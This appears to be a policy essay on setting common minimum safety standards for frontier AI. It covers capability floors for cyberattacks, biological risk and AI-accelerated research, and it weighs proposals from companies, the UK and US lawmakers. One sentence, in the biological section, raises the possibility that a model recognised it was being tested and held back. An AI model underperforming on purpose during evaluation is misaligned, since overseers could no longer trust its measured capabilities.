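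The rule for avoiding action on a single fluke needs more work. The researchers would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method they name, Clopper–Pearson, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would trigger the floor 40% of the time with ten attempts and 79% of the time with thirty. If the lower end of a 95% interval had to be above 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten attempts. Mythos Preview would have met that test, but GPT-5.5 would not.

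The limit on tokens matters too, because models do better with more tokens and the researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off. A model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed for an attacker who can pay for a billion.

Two companies' models had passed this floor by April 2026, so regulators can no longer use it to identify which new models are unusually dangerous. The researchers propose higher levels for models that find software flaws on their own and for models that break into well-defended networks unaided. A regulator starting now would need to settle those levels first.

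### Why the paper has no biological floor

Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody knows how often people would attempt them with AI, how likely they would be to succeed or how many people they would harm. Researchers can eventually catch a bad estimate about cybercrime by comparing it with records of real incidents. For biological attacks, they have to ask experts about events that have never happened, with nothing to check the answers against.

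The paper divides a biological attack into stages, from planning it to avoiding detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If planning succeeds half the time and two laboratory stages succeed 10% of the time each, the overall chance is 0.5%. AI that made planning certain to succeed would only double that, to 1%, while AI that raised both laboratory stages to 30% would make it nine times higher, at 4.5%.

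Most existing tests measure knowledge, which helps mainly with planning. Leading models scored about 52% on one test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for experts, but answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping someone carry it out.

Anthropic's trials come closer, because they compare the plans people produce with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and outsiders can't repeat them, so these differences could be due to chance. A model may also have recognised that it was being tested and held back.

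The researchers found no test that covers the whole attack, still leaves room for models to improve and has support from several companies. They describe what a common minimum would look like once such evidence exists, but don't give a level that a regulator could use today.

Basing a common minimum on the companies' own wording wouldn't solve the problem. All three have a lower biological threshold for helping people with limited skills or resources, but Anthropic said in April 2026 that its version was too vague to apply with confidence. It also said that its higher threshold, read literally, described help that "many models already" give.

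In the meantime, a regulator could set a minimum standard for how developers respond to uncertainty. It could require them to strengthen safeguards whenever their tests can't rule out serious help with a biological weapon, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all chose to do in 2025. It could also require every developer to run the same trial, which would begin to supply the missing evidence.

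### A floor for AI that speeds up AI research

AI that automates AI research could make models improve faster than developers and governments can respond. All three companies have thresholds for this. Anthropic's applies if AI capabilities advance at twice the expected rate and automation is a plausible cause. OpenAI's applies if a model makes it possible to develop a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts several months. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating".

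From these, the paper derives a floor that all three companies appear to have accepted already, which is progress at five or more times the earlier trend for at least three months. It argues that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are equivalent. A year at twice the normal rate produces 24 months of progress in 12, and three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months of progress in three, so both gain 12 months.

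The researchers measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 points a year between two older Claude models. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

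But the two thresholds are equivalent only when the faster pace lasts exactly that long. A company that advanced at four times the trend for a year would gain 36 months, three times as much as in either example, and never reach the floor. Mythos Preview's pace was already above Anthropic's factor of two, although it hadn't lasted a year and nobody had shown that automation caused it.

A simpler option would be to apply the common minimum whenever a company gained 12 months on the trend within any one-year period, regardless of how it made the gain. By that measure, Anthropic gained about seven months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

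Either version would lag, because a new model's score measures how fast research went before that model could help with it. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, unless auditors knew when it had finished training the model. The score also can't show whether automation or extra computing power caused the acceleration. The researchers reply that faster progress calls for more caution whatever the cause, since it leaves everyone less time to prepare.

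### Who could set the floor

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to set a common minimum themselves, through an industry standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-run body that oversees US brokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Certification would be useful for the White House accord, whose signatories each choose their own auditor.

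The plan leaves out much of what gives FINRA its power. US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can expel firms that break its rules. A federal agency has to approve those rules. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't get enough support within the Trump administration. They now plan to go ahead without that oversight, and nobody has set out what the new body could do to a member that broke the rules.

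The UK government is taking a softer approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), its AI Security Institute promises to work with developers on the practices they most urgently need, especially for risks that appear while a model is still in development. The results could later inform formal standards, but the institute isn't seeking to make anything compulsory.

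It couldn't do so alone in any case. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but a tester that needs a company's permission to return may hesitate to criticise it. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the UK's approach, including the lack of powers to compel access to models and the lack of a definition of acceptable risk.

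*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short American policy document with no named author, would have the federal government set the common minimum. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would follow the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to their models. Defence contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm.

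The document calls on the agencies to publish the scale within six months. That may be possible for cyberattacks, where tests already exist. For biological weapons, officials would have as little evidence as the researchers did, though they might have classified information that helps.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has outlined a law that would apply earlier in a model's development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

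Several bills in Congress take a similar approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation scheme, and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. None would override stronger state laws, so their requirements would be minimums.

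### Likely effects of each proposal

| Proposal | Attention | Learning | Strictness | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority | Saves time only if governments accept its assessments | Members could pool results, but outsiders might not see them | Members could set a low floor, or leave | Founding companies could resist changes |
| UK best practice | Adds little paperwork | Strong if the institute publishes its methods | Cannot require anything | Low while the advice is voluntary |
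| Government hazard scale | Examiners take up staff time but could replace some written reports | Examiners could compare companies | High if the safeguards are binding | High if several agencies must agree to every change |
| Amodei's outline | Adds assessments, but also time to do them | Evaluators could compare companies | High, since the government could block training | Depends on how much detail the law fixes |

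The waiting period in Amodei's outline could relieve the shortage of expert time. In the earlier example, ten evaluators had four weeks and spent a fifth of their time on explanations for four authorities. A 60-day wait would give them about 86 person-weeks, so the same explanations would take less than a tenth of their time, and they could do far more testing before the model began to help build its successor. The law would need to define "much stronger", perhaps as a rise of a set number of points on a capability index.

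A common minimum doesn't save developers any time if it is added to every existing rule. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, Londono (2026) proposes solving this with a single federal statute that overrides the state laws. A less drastic solution is to let states keep stricter requirements but make them accept federal test results and incident reports.

Learning depends more on common tests than on common rules. In July 2026, a network of ten members, including the United States, the EU and Japan, completed its first joint guidance on evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If its members ran the same tests, they could compare results even if their laws differed.

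Lock-in would be most likely if legislators wrote a specific test into law. A statute that named the 32-step network test and its 100 million tokens could become outdated as quickly as the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Legislators could instead require developers to meet the regulator's current tests and require the regulator to review those tests every six months. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports gradual changes of this kind, with agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as capabilities grow. The regulator would also need permission to drop tests that were no longer useful, or developers would have to keep running them alongside the new ones.

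### The objection that large companies would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

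Large companies could misuse a common minimum by making it so expensive to meet that smaller rivals drop out, or so easy that they don't have to change anything themselves. Signs of the first would be rules that apply regardless of a model's capabilities, such as requiring every developer to employ a large team. A sign of the second would be thresholds that those companies' own models never cross.

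The best argument for a common minimum is that it would give these companies less control than they have now, when each writes its own framework and decides whether it has complied. If a published test triggers the safeguards, a rival can run the test itself and see whether the founders' models should have passed. Cohere isn't a neutral critic either, since its framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed, but Gomez could still be right about who should write the rules.

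This defence is weak for a body that three companies control. It would be stronger if smaller developers and independent experts held a majority of votes and a government agency could reject the rules. Companies could also exert control through funding. Hassabis has said that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, because the tests need expensive experts and computing power. A compulsory fee would make it harder for a company to punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing its funding.

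### The burden on small and open-weight developers

A floor based on capabilities needn't cost small developers much. Ten attempts at the network test, each with 100 million tokens, would use a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million, plus staff time. A government institute could run the test for free. If a developer's model failed every attempt, the developer wouldn't have to do anything more about cyberattacks.

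Developers that publish their models' weights have a more serious complaint, because the rule would in effect ban open release of models above the floor. Under the paper's estimates, exposure for a model like Mythos Preview would have to be limited to about 1.5% of the public level, but publishing its weights would raise exposure to 200% of the public level. Safeguards can't make up the difference if users can remove them. Researchers and small firms would lose the chance to study and adapt these models.

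It might also achieve little if developers elsewhere ignored it. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the more recent gap held for Mythos Preview, an open model would match its cyber abilities between August and November 2026.

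Supporters of a common minimum can answer that even a few months' delay is valuable, because defenders can use the restricted model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have a similar model to exploit them. The delay helps less against biological weapons, since a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

Regulators could also loosen the rule once an equally capable open model was available, because another one would add less harm. But they should base such a change on a model that people can download and test. Relying on a competitor's expected release could set off the same gradual loosening that critics fear from the clauses in the companies' own frameworks.

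### The objection that one mistake would reach everyone

If a single body sets the common minimum and gets it wrong, every developer could make the same mistake. With separate frameworks, some developers might get it right.

Whether a shared framework makes people safer depends on the harm. Suppose each framework has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If 12 developers use independent frameworks, there is a 93% chance that at least one developer misses it (1 − 0.8¹²). If they all use the same framework, there is only a 20% chance that it misses the danger, but if it does, all 12 developers miss it. On average, 2.4 developers miss the danger either way.

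If an attacker needs only one unprotected model, as might be true for building a biological weapon, the shared framework is much safer. If harm rises in proportion to the number of unprotected models, the two approaches are equally safe on average. If society can cope with two or three failures but not with twelve at once, separate frameworks are safer. The real gap would be smaller than the one between 93% and 20%, because the developers' frameworks aren't fully independent.

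A shared mistake is also harder to discover, because no developer's results stand out. This is a good reason to make the common rule a floor and let developers add different tests of their own. If the floor missed 20% of dangers and a developer's own tests caught 80% of those, its chance of missing a given danger would fall to 4%. It could then warn the regulator and the other developers, provided the rules required it to share its findings.
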